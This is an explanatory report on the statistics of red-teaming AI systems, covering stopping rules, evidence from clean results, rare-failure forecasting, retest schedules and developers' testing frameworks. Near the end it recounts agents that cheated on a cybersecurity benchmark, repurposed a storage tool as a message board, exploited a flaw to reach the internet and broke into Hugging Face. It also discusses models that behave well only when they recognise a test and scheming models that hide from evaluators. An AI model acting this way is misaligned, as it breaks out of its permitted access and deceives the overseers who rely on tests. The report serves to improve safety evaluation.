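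For a capability test, an upper bound helps the evaluator set a step limit that lets the agent finish most of the tasks it can complete. Lotan and colleagues suggest using the same method for unsafe behaviour, but they did not test this. If more than 10% of cases never produce a hit, no finite number of steps can cover 90% of cases. A lower bound doesn't have this problem, since a case that never produces a hit also survives the first 20 attempts. Red teams should therefore prefer the lower bound for claims about how long a system holds out.

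### Matching the rule to the aim

The rules answer different questions, so an evaluator should choose one by what the result is for.

| Aim | Suitable rule | Chosen in advance | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness to repair | Stop at the first confirmed hit | What counts as a hit | How often the failure occurs |
| Decide whether a failure rate is acceptable | Wald's test or an e-process | The rates to test and the tolerated errors | The exact rate |
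| Estimate a rate | optstop or a confidence sequence | The width of the interval | Whether very rare hits occur |
| Predict how long a system holds out | A lower bound on attempts | The coverage and the budget | How long any one prompt will hold out |

A stopping rule that works well for one aim can be useless for another. An interval from 0.5% to 5.3% meets optstop's target of 5 percentage points, but it contains both rates the insurer wants to tell apart. Wald's test can fail a chatbot after two hits in two conversations, which is enough to settle the insurer's question, but it would be absurd to estimate from those two conversations that the chatbot fails every time.

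A campaign can combine the stopping rules if each has its own sample. The insurer's evaluator might run Wald's test on random conversations to decide about the release, and separately search for weaknesses on each kind of claim until one is confirmed.

### Hits that come just after the stop

Any of these rules can end a campaign or a run just before an attack succeeds. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a test of agent security with 21 scenarios, an attacking model changes its approach each round based on the defending model's last response. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded in the first round, and between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded when allowed up to 15 rounds. An evaluator who stopped every run after one round would have had a precise estimate of nearly zero, and more one-round trials would only have made it more precise. Optstop can't correct this error because it changes the number of trials,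 not their length.

Wald's test carries a known risk of stopping before a failure appears. If the chatbot fails in 1% of conversations, 48% of campaigns end after 72 conversations without a failure, and the chance of at least one failure in the next 72 is 52%. Stopping then is correct for an insurer that considers a 1% failure rate acceptable. If one forbidden promise could ruin the company, 1% is too high, and the evaluator should start again with a much lower acceptable rate and a much larger budget.

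Late hits in agent runs are harder to allow for, because all the rules use earlier results to predict later ones. Mythos 5, for example, did not publish its malicious package until about action 1,400. The best protection is to continue a few stopped runs well past the usual limit, choosing them at random as PROBE does. If an evaluator stops 100 conversations after 10 turns each, continuing 10 of those without a hit for up to 90 more turns takes at most 900 turns, compared with 1,000 for the original campaign. If 20% of the conversations without a hit would produce one in those extra turns, the sample has an 89% chance of revealing at least one. If only 5% would, the chance is 40%. Random selection also lets the evaluator weight the extra hits and include them in an estimate.

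More rounds with the same attacker may not be the best use of extra effort. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone. A stopping rule based on only one attacker's results gives no information about what others would find, so part of the effort held in reserve should go to a different attacker.

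## What a clean result proves

Suppose the insurer's evaluator completes the planned campaign without finding a failure. The chatbot may be safe, or the campaign may have missed a weakness. The evaluator can calculate how strongly the result favours the first explanation over the second. When failures are rare, the result often favours it only slightly.

### The rule of three

If each trial has probability p of a hit and the trials are independent, all n come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

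p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. Fifty-nine clean conversations give an upper bound of 5%, which is why the insurer's shortest fixed test was that long. Kaur applies the exact formula to public test sets. AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests, so a clean run puts the hit rate below 0.57%, or one in 174.

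The 0.57% figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. A system with a rate above 0.57% would have produced at least one hit in at least 95% of such campaigns. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.57%.

A test needs a very large number of runs to show that failures are very rare. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it takes about three billion clean runs to show, by sampling alone, a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

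When a harm takes several steps, the evaluator can get a tighter upper bound on its probability by testing each step separately. This splitting method is used for engine parts, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) uses a version of it to certify the risk of a whole agent campaign. In an invented example, an agent must pass three checkpoints before it can do damage. The evaluator starts 100 runs just before each checkpoint, and the agent fails to pass in every run. With 95% confidence in all three bounds together, the agent has at most a 4.0% chance of passing each checkpoint, and so at most about a one in 15,000 chance of passing all three. Three hundred clean runs from the beginning would give a bound of only one in 100. The calculation fails if the agent can go around a checkpoint, or if the evaluator's starting points are less dangerous than the situations an agent would reach by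 itself.

### The likelihood ratio

To decide on a release, the insurer needs to know how much a clean result favours an acceptable chatbot over an unsafe one. Let q₁ be the hit rate if the chatbot is unsafe and q₀ the hit rate if it is acceptable. The probability of n clean trials is (1 − q₁)^n in the first case and (1 − q₀)^n in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*:

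[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

Multiplying the earlier odds that the chatbot is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. Wald's sequential test updates the same ratio after each trial.

Kaur works out what the formula implies for AI evaluations. The work is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and Kaur belongs to the research arm of APIsec, a security company. Readers can check the algebra, but the failure rates in the examples are best treated as assumptions.

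Suppose "unsafe" means a hit rate of 1% and "acceptable" means 0.5%. Each clean trial multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, so it takes 138 clean trials to halve them and 458 to cut them to a tenth. If the odds start even, the probability that the chatbot is unsafe falls to 33% after 138 clean trials and to 9% after 458. Rarer failures need many more:

| Unsafe rate against acceptable rate | Clean trials to halve the odds | To cut them to a tenth | To cut them to a hundredth |
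|---|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Which column to use depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe chatbot is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the odds that the chatbot is unsafe start even, the insurer should release it only after those odds have fallen to 1 to 100.

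Evidence is often easier to add up in *bits*, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. If an unsafe chatbot fails in 0.1% of trials and a safe one in 0.05%, 520 clean trials provide only 0.38 bits of evidence. They would lower the probability that the chatbot is unsafe from 50% to 44%.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If an unsafe chatbot fails in 1% of trials and an acceptable one in 0.5%, 520 clean trials provide 3.8 bits of evidence, and one failure in 520 trials provides 2.8. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the acceptable chatbot. An unsafe one would have failed about five times on average, so a single failure is a fairly good sign. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the unsafe chatbot by 0.6 bits, while a clean run would favour the acceptable one by only 0.38.

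### Intensity and the strength of the evidence

A more intense procedure can make each clean trial far more informative. In one of Kaur's examples, a full adaptive campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable. If unsafe systems failed on 0.1% of individual prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, the evaluator would need about 4,400 clean prompts to learn as much.

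A clean result is evidence of safety only if the campaign breaks unsafe systems more often than acceptable ones. If it breaks 90% of both, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a clean result provides no evidence. If it breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns together provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than a single clean campaign in the first example. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a clean result would be strong evidence.

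Pushing harder can even weaken the evidence. Suppose the insurer accepts that its chatbot may give in after a very long conversation, because hardly any customer would insist for that long. (The hit rates are invented.)

| Turn limit | Hit rate if unsafe | Hit rate if acceptable | Evidence from one clean conversation | Evidence per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 1% | 0.14 bits | 3.4 bits |
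| 16 | 60% | 10% | 1.17 bits | 7.3 bits |
| 64 | 95% | 90% | 1.00 bits | 1.6 bits |

Sixteen turns is the best of the three limits. At 64 turns, a clean conversation takes four times as many turns and provides slightly less evidence, and even an acceptable chatbot would produce one only 10% of the time. An evaluator searching for failures looks for the most cumulative hazard per unit of testing effort, but one who wants a clean result to be informative should look for the largest difference in cumulative hazard between unsafe and acceptable systems.

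Kaur chose the 90% and 10% to illustrate the formula, and real values are hard to obtain. Estimating q₁ requires a *positive control*, a system the evaluator knows to be unsafe. The insurer could plant a weakness in test copies of the chatbot and count how many the campaign breaks. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires systems the evaluator knows to be acceptable.

Estimates from a small number of controls are also very uncertain. If a campaign breaks nine of ten unsafe copies and one of ten acceptable ones, then within the 95% bounds, q₁ could be as low as 61% and q₀ as high as 39%. With those values, a clean campaign provides 0.6 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. An evaluator who can't measure q₀ can assume a high value, which tends to understate the evidence.

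### Clean at one intensity, broken at another

A chatbot that never gives in within 4 turns may do so within 40, and the rule of three for the short conversations places no limit on the long ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how large the difference can be. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any jailbreak, and compared a single response per request with 10,000 responses per request. These are the shares of requests that produced at least one harmful response:

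| Model | 1 response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B look almost equally safe after one response but very different after 10,000. The automated judge may have flagged some of the later responses by mistake, and such mistakes accumulate as the number of responses grows. But if the judge was wrong equally often on every model, its mistakes could account for at most the 17.9% seen on Olmo-3-7B.

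A clean result for one wording of a request doesn't show that the model will respond safely to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase requests without trying to make them more effective, and the estimated chance of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

### Related trials

Prompts written from one template are not independent trials, so n of them count as fewer than n. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*,

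1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. For 500 prompts in 20 families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 500 prompts then provide about as much information as 147 independent ones.

This correction is only approximate for a clean result, and Kaur recommends a model in which hit rates vary between families. If the rates follow a Beta distribution, the upper bound in this example rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. The rule of three with 147 trials would give 2.0%.

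An adaptive campaign is the extreme case, because an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last response, has completed only one trial of the procedure. A second trial means starting again with a different tester or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt. Kaur thinks that counting each probe as a separate trial is the most likely way to misuse the likelihood ratio in the evaluator's favour.

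### Good behaviour during the test

A model that recognises the test may behave well only during it, which would make its hit rate lower than the q₁ in the formula. If an unsafe model always recognises the campaign in Kaur's first example and never fails during it, the ratio becomes 1/0.9, or 1.11. A clean result is then weak evidence that the model is unsafe, because an acceptable model would have failed 10% of the time.

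More trials can't rule out that an unsafe model recognised the whole campaign as a test and behaved well throughout. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of doing this, it has at least a 20% chance of producing a clean result, so no number of clean trials can reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of five. A positive control may not reveal the problem either, because the planted weakness can show up in a test copy that doesn't recognise the test, even when the real system does recognise it.

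### Forecasts for real use

The simplest forecast multiplies the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. After a clean test, this forecast is zero however short the test was, because the measured rate is zero. It is safer to use the upper bound on the failure rate. After 520 clean conversations, that bound is still about 5,700 forbidden promises per million conversations.

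Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a clean test by measuring how close each query came to a hit. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 0.1% will nearly always look clean in an ordinary test. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words or by sampling many responses.
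2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of their rarity. The highest score among 1,000 queries counts as roughly one in 1,000.
4. Extend the line to the volume of real use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Suppose the line for a test of 1,000 queries passes through 0.1% at a rarity of one in 100 and 1% at one in 1,000. Over that range −ln p loses a third of its value, falling from 6.9 to 4.6, and it loses a third of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The forecast is therefore 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

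Jones and colleagues tested the straight-line method mainly on requests to Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. In a broader comparison, the forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Fitting a normal curve to all the scores gave a forecast that was too low 72% of the time. The straight-line method's average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of its forecasts were very far off.

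Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one specific sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked them for a key piece of information, which is closer to what an evaluator wants to know. The average error in that experiment was only a factor of 1.5.

The forecasts can also help with scheduling. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap red-teaming model with many queries and an expensive one with few. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

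Sampling enough responses for step 1 takes a lot of compute when p is tiny. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. About 500 samples are then enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000. The technique requires access to the model's weights, so it is of little use to an outside evaluator of a closed model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to estimate such probabilities and suggests using the results in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

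The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Public test sets may not meet the first condition. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur had no collection of real attacks to compare them with. The line also depends on only ten scores, and Jones and colleagues tested it only on query volumes up to about a thousand times the size of the test.

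A later check by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, was less favourable. It used real prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a response begins with an offensive word. Forecasts made from 44 test prompts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true worst case was between 5 and 246 times as high as predicted. But 44 prompts is less than half the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used, and with more prompts the errors could go the other way. On a closely related score for one small model, the average forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts but too high from 5,000 or 25,000.

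Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to the assumptions that the highest scores continue in a straight line and that the test includes the kinds of query that go worst in real use. Suppose one query in 10,000 asks about a claim in a way that confuses an insurer's chatbot. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while 100,000 real queries will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the forecast is based entirely on other queries and may be far too low.

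Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for new queries, but their test was easier. They randomly divided 7,725 paraphrases into a test set and a set of "real" queries only 2.3 times as large, so nearly every request had wordings in both. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often twelve models use extreme amounts of computing resources, and finds that the rate varies greatly with the source of the prompts. The insurer should therefore forecast from a sample of its own customers' questions.

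### What the report has to state

A reader can apply these calculations only if the evaluator reports what went into the test. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both hits and trials. None gave the information needed to judge how closely related the trials were.

The evaluator has to report the *intensity* of the probes, including the limit on turns or tokens, the number of attempts per case and the attacker. The evaluator should also report how the judge defines a hit and, if there was a positive control, how many of the known-unsafe systems the same procedure broke.

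The *number of trials* needs a unit, such as prompts or responses. Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 had given a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted failed prompts rather than failed responses. A reader can use this count to estimate how many prompts fail, but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

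The *selection rule* determines what a clean result covers. If an adaptive schedule uses 50 of 100 conversations on dental claims and divides the rest among nine other kinds, a clean result puts the hit rate on dental claims below about 6%. Each of the other kinds gets five or six conversations, and after six clean conversations the hit rate could still be as high as 39%.

The *stopping rule* should cover abandoned campaigns as well as the reported one. If the evaluator can run the insurer's test of 59 conversations up to five times and report only a clean run, a chatbot that fails 5% of the time passes 22% of the time instead of 4.8%.

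For the insurer's chatbot, the evaluator could report no hits in 300 conversations of up to 16 turns each, using questions drawn at random from last month's customers. The evaluator would add that the number of conversations was fixed in advance and that this was the only campaign on this version. A reader could then calculate that at most about 1% of such conversations lead to a forbidden promise, and would know that nobody had tested the chatbot with a customer who insists for 40 turns.

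## When to test again

A clean report on the insurer's chatbot goes out of date as the company changes the system and customers ask questions in new ways, so the evaluator has to decide how long to wait before the next campaign. Testing too often wastes money on a chatbot that has hardly changed, but waiting too long lets new failures do damage for months.

### Inspection theory

Reliability engineers have the same problem with equipment whose faults stay hidden until somebody checks, such as a fire alarm or a standby generator. Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan published the basic theory in 1963 in *Optimum Checking Procedures*. In their model, each check has a fixed cost, and a hidden fault costs a fixed amount per unit of time until a check reveals it. Evenly spaced checks are best if a fault is equally likely to appear at any time. If equipment becomes more prone to faults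 with age, checks should generally become more frequent.

Their checks never miss a fault, but a red-teaming campaign can. Later reliability models allow for this, and a simple version is enough here. Suppose new failures arrive at an average rate of λ per week, and each costs d per week until the evaluator finds it and the developer repairs it. The evaluator runs a campaign every T weeks. Each campaign costs c and finds any given failure with probability β. (In Wald's test, β meant the tolerated chance of a wrong pass.)

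1. A new failure can arrive at any point between two campaigns, so the next campaign is T/2 weeks away on average.
2. If every campaign has the same chance β of finding the failure, it takes 1/β campaigns on average. The failure therefore survives for another 1/β − 1 intervals after the first campaign.
3. In total it lasts T/2 + (1/β − 1)T weeks, which simplifies to T(1/β − 1/2).
4. Multiplying by d gives the cost of one failure, and multiplying by λ gives the weekly cost of all of them. The campaigns themselves cost c/T per week.

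The total weekly cost is

c/T + λdT(1/β − 1/2).

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λd(1/β − 1/2), equals zero, which gives

T = √(c/[λd(1/β − 1/2)]).

At that interval the two terms are equal, and the weekly cost is 2√(λd × c(1/β − 1/2)). If campaigns never miss a fault, the best interval is √(2c/(λd)), which matches Barlow, Hunter and Proschan's result when faults rarely appear between checks.

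An evaluator can only guess λ and d, but a rough guess is good enough. If the true λd is four times the guess, the interval is twice as long as it should be, and the weekly cost is 25% above the minimum.

### Intensity and interval as one choice

Suppose the insurer's chatbot develops a new weakness every two weeks on average, and each weakness costs $20,000 a week in wrongful promises. In thousands of dollars, λd is then 10. The evaluator can choose between a light campaign and a heavy one. (These numbers are invented, but campaign costs of this size do occur. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, report that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each to test on one benchmark.)

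| Campaign | Cost c | Chance β of finding a failure | c(1/β − 1/2) | Best interval | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 | 50% | 30.0 | 1.2 weeks | 34.6 |
| Heavy | 40 | 90% | 24.4 | 2.6 weeks | 31.3 |

The heavy campaign is cheaper overall because the evaluator can run it less than half as often. The rate λ and the damage d affect both campaigns equally, so the evaluator can first pick the campaign with the lowest c(1/β − 1/2) and then work out the interval.

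Changing the intensity without changing the interval can raise the weekly cost. Running the heavy campaign every 1.2 weeks would cost 41.7 a week, and running the light one every 2.6 weeks would cost 46.2.

Doubling the light campaign doesn't help either. Two light campaigns run back to back cost 40 and find 75% of failures if their results are independent, so c(1/β − 1/2) rises from 30 to 33.3. The evaluator would do better to spread them out. A campaign that costs 40 has to find more than 80% of failures to beat the light one. It might do so if its longer conversations bring out weaknesses that short ones tend to miss. If a heavy campaign can also do harm outside the test, c should include the expected damage.

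### Failures that never show at low intensity

The formula assumes that a campaign misses failures by chance and that the next campaign is just as likely to find them. It therefore underestimates the cost of light campaigns if some failures are much harder to find than others. Suppose the light campaign finds half of the failures 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average detection probability β is still 50%, but the average of 1/β is 5.6 instead of 2, and the lowest possible weekly cost rises from 34.6 to 63.6.

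Repeating a low-intensity campaign won't find failures that appear only at higher intensity. Suppose one in ten new weaknesses appears only after forty turns of insistence, and every conversation in the light campaign ends after ten turns. The campaign never finds these weaknesses, so they accumulate and add 1 to the weekly cost every week. After a year they cost 52 a week, more than all the other failures and campaigns combined.

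The evaluator could add a heavy campaign every eight weeks to catch the hidden weaknesses. If it finds 90% of them, the light campaigns, heavy campaigns and remaining damage total about 40 a week, or somewhat less because the heavy campaigns also find ordinary weaknesses. Using only heavy campaigns would still give a lower total, 31.3 a week.

Failures that light campaigns cannot find never appear in their records. To check for such failures, the evaluator can take each failure found in a heavy campaign and try many times to reproduce it at the light intensity. If some never reappear, that is a reason to abandon the light campaign or raise its limits.

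### Calendars, triggers and random dates

Most organisations start with a fixed schedule. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests testing high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk ones every six months, with extra tests after a significant change such as a model upgrade. It offers these intervals as a starting point and does not calculate them. By the formula, halving the interval makes sense when new failures do four times as much damage per week. Microsoft's intervals would be far too long for the insurer, because even the heavy campaign costs 82.5 a week when the evaluator runs it quarterly. A quarter would be the best interval if λd were about one twenty-sixth as large.

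Microsoft also recommends repeating the original attack scenarios and adding new ones each time. If an agent fails a new scenario after a model update, Microsoft calls this a security regression. But the old version might have failed that scenario too, and the evaluator can find out only by running the scenario on both versions.

Under a trigger-based schedule, specific events prompt testing. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing when a model exceeds the previous best on general capability benchmarks, in training or in deployment. It also suggests testing after significant changes to the system, such as adding web search, a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Other people's research can also be a trigger, because it may give users new ways to draw out a model's abilities. The Frontier Model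 Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessments particularly valuable when a model approaches a capability threshold or a developer introduces new safeguards.

Triggers greatly shorten how long weaknesses last when failures arrive together with visible changes. Suppose the insurer updates its chatbot every eight weeks and every new weakness comes with an update. If the evaluator tests immediately after each update, a weakness does no damage before the first campaign, and each campaign that misses it leaves it in place for another eight weeks. The average duration is then 8 × (1/β − 1) weeks. Weaknesses can also arise between updates, for instance when customers share a new trick.

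| Timing of the heavy campaign | Weekly cost if all weaknesses come with updates | Weekly cost if one fifth arise between updates |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2.6 weeks, regardless of updates | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| After each update | 13.9 | 21.9 |
| After each update and halfway to the next | 14.4 | 18.4 |

The extra campaign halfway through adds almost nothing to the total cost in the first case and lowers it in the second, so it is a sensible precaution for an evaluator who doesn't know where new weaknesses come from. A single light campaign after each update would be much more expensive, at 82.5 a week, because half of the weaknesses would survive for at least eight weeks.

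Random dates are useful when somebody could prepare for the test. For example, a supplier who knows the date could switch on stricter filters for that week. But if a test is equally likely every day, some gaps are very long, and new failures are more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one. The average wait until the next campaign is then T instead of T/2, which raises the lowest weekly cost of the heavy campaign from 31.3 to 42.2.

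Testing on one random day within each fixed period of about two and a half weeks costs only 33.1 a week and still keeps the exact date secret. It doesn't stop a model from recognising a test by its content.

### Intervals that depend on the last result

An evaluator who doesn't know how quickly failures arrive can learn this from the results of each campaign. The evaluator has reason to wait longer before the next campaign if the last one found no failures, and to test again sooner if it found one.

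*Cadence* (Wang, Ye et al., 2026) applies this rule on a much shorter timescale. Its scheduler inspects coding agents while they work, and measures the interval between inspections in steps of their task instead of weeks. At each inspection, a language model acting as a monitor reads what the agent has done since the last one. If the work is on track or has only minor faults, the monitor gives advice and lengthens the interval by a fixed amount, up to a maximum. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the agent's next step, has it write a new one, and resets the interval to its starting value.

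Wang and colleagues first tried fixed intervals on 300 real software bugs. An unmonitored agent had fixed 145 of them and failed on 155. They ran the agent again with an inspection every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. On the bugs it had failed to fix, it succeeded 23.9% of the time with an inspection every 3 steps and 14.2% with one every 15. On the bugs it had already fixed, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval, and inspecting every 15 steps used a third fewer tokens than inspecting every 3. Frequent inspection was therefore worth the extra tokens only on the bugs the agent had failed to fix. Part of each change may be due to chance, because an agent that tries the same bug twice doesn't always get the same result.

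In the same study, a monitor with predefined triggers never intervened in 35 of the 152 tasks that failed under it. In those 35 tasks, the agents had made reasoning errors, such as repairing the wrong part of the program, that matched none of the triggers. A retest schedule based only on triggers can likewise miss problems that its triggers don't cover.

With the full adaptive system, one agent fixed 76 more of the 300 bugs than it had without a monitor, and another fixed 47 more. These gains come from both the monitor's advice and its timing, so they don't show how much an adaptive interval contributes. Helping an agent finish a task is also easier to measure than finding a rare failure.

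The main danger in scheduling retests is lengthening the interval after a light campaign finds nothing. Suppose new weaknesses arrive on average either every two weeks or every twenty, and the last campaign was four weeks ago and left none behind. A heavy campaign now would find nothing with a probability of 17% at the fast rate and 84% at the slow one, so that result would cut the odds of the fast rate to about a fifth of their previous value. For a light campaign the probabilities are 37% and 90%, so finding nothing would cut the odds only to about two fifths.

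The best interval also grows only with the square root of the time between failures. At the slow rate, the heavy campaign is due about every eight weeks, only three times the interval at the fast rate. An evaluator who believes failures never occur less often than at the slow rate can use eight weeks as the maximum interval. A new model should reset the interval even after a long clean record, because that record comes from the previous model.

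### Intervals in company frameworks and the EU code

AI developers first tied their retests to *effective compute*, the computation used to train a model, adjusted for more efficient methods. Under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI would test whenever it more than doubled effective compute or made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required a test after every fourfold increase and also every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for a test after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A tenfold increase would have triggered three tests at OpenAI and one at each of the others.

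All three companies have since loosened or replaced these rules. Anthropic's October 2024 version kept the fourfold increase but extended the three months to six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Its February 2026 rewrite set a schedule for publishing risk reports, with one due every three to six months. In its 2025 versions, Google DeepMind dropped the sixfold figure and described testing its most powerful models regularly.

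OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in April 2025. Its framework then required tests of every frontier model due for release and of agents that were a substantial advance, even if only OpenAI's staff used them. Changes in deployment, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model, could also require a new assessment. OpenAI was re-evaluating its safety practices in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so those rules may change again.

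The move away from compute has some justification, because a new tool or a better way of prompting can make a model more dangerous without further training, and a compute threshold misses both. But an outsider could in principle check whether a company had tested after a doubling of compute, while a promise to test "regularly" commits the company to very little.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines triggers with a fixed schedule. Developers who sign it carry out lighter tests at points they define in advance, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. They also update their safety report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip an update if the model and its use have not changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has passed a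 full assessment.

The exemption for unchanged models would be risky by itself, because attackers keep learning. The code partly addresses this risk by requiring an update whenever a developer has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. It also requires independent assessments in some circumstances (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

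### The Hugging Face incident

Most of these rules help little if a model does harm while its developer is still building or testing it, as happened in July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, spanning four and a half days. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) dates the first of these to 02:28 UTC on July 9. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, and the company cut off their access on July 13.

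There had been warnings weeks earlier. The agents had turned Artifactory, a tool for storing software, into a message board, Axios reports, and later used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It also concludes in its technical report on the incident that its production guardrails would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

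Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the *final checkpoint*, the version of a model about to go on sale, could not have caught the incident. Apollo, which tests models for deception, gives three reasons why such tests are generally insufficient. Some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Finally, models may recognise the tests.

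Apollo is right about timing, because a test just before release cannot prevent something that happened earlier in development. It is less clear that earlier tests would have prevented it. If the evaluator had run a campaign every 2.6 weeks, there would have been only a 25% chance of one falling within those four and a half days. A campaign in June might have revealed the agents' tendencies, but OpenAI's own staff already had early signals and did not act on them in time.

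Apollo's second reason fits the incident best. An outsider who reviewed OpenAI's procedures in June could have asked, without predicting what the agents would do, why internal runs lacked the guardrails that the company used for its products.

### Tests during training

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) also argues that outsiders should examine how a model develops. Its concern is *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. It argues that a scheming model can escape detection in a final test only if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and evaluators can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier version of the model might behave suspiciously before it has learned to hide this, or before further training has removed the visible signs.

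Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment, which give evaluators access to different things:

- *Checkpoint evaluations* test versions of the model saved during training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for the evaluator, or the evaluator can question the model directly and adapt to its answers.
- *Data inspections* cover the training examples, the practice environments, and records of what the model did in them and how it was rewarded. They can show whether training rewarded the behaviour that a test has found.
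- *Process reviews* cover the developer's decisions. The developer records each problem it noticed during training and what it changed in response.

More frequent testing can make tests less effective at finding failures, a problem that process reviews address. Each time a developer finds bad behaviour, it can retrain the model until the test comes back clean. Each repair may be reasonable, but after many rounds the remaining failures are mostly ones that the tests miss. This lowers β in the inspection formula, so an evaluator who still uses the old value will wait too long to test again and trust clean results too much.

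Apollo thinks scheming is probably much easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. According to Apollo, nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside an experiment, so its methods can't yet be tested on a real case. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. Its answer to the concern about delay is convincing, at least for assessments that don't hold up training, because evaluators can work while training continues, whereas testing the finished model takes up time just before release.

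### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* works inside the developer's organisation for weeks or months, with access to its systems and staff. The main advantage for scheduling is that an evaluator who sees a strange result can start a test the next day, without waiting for the company to announce a new model.

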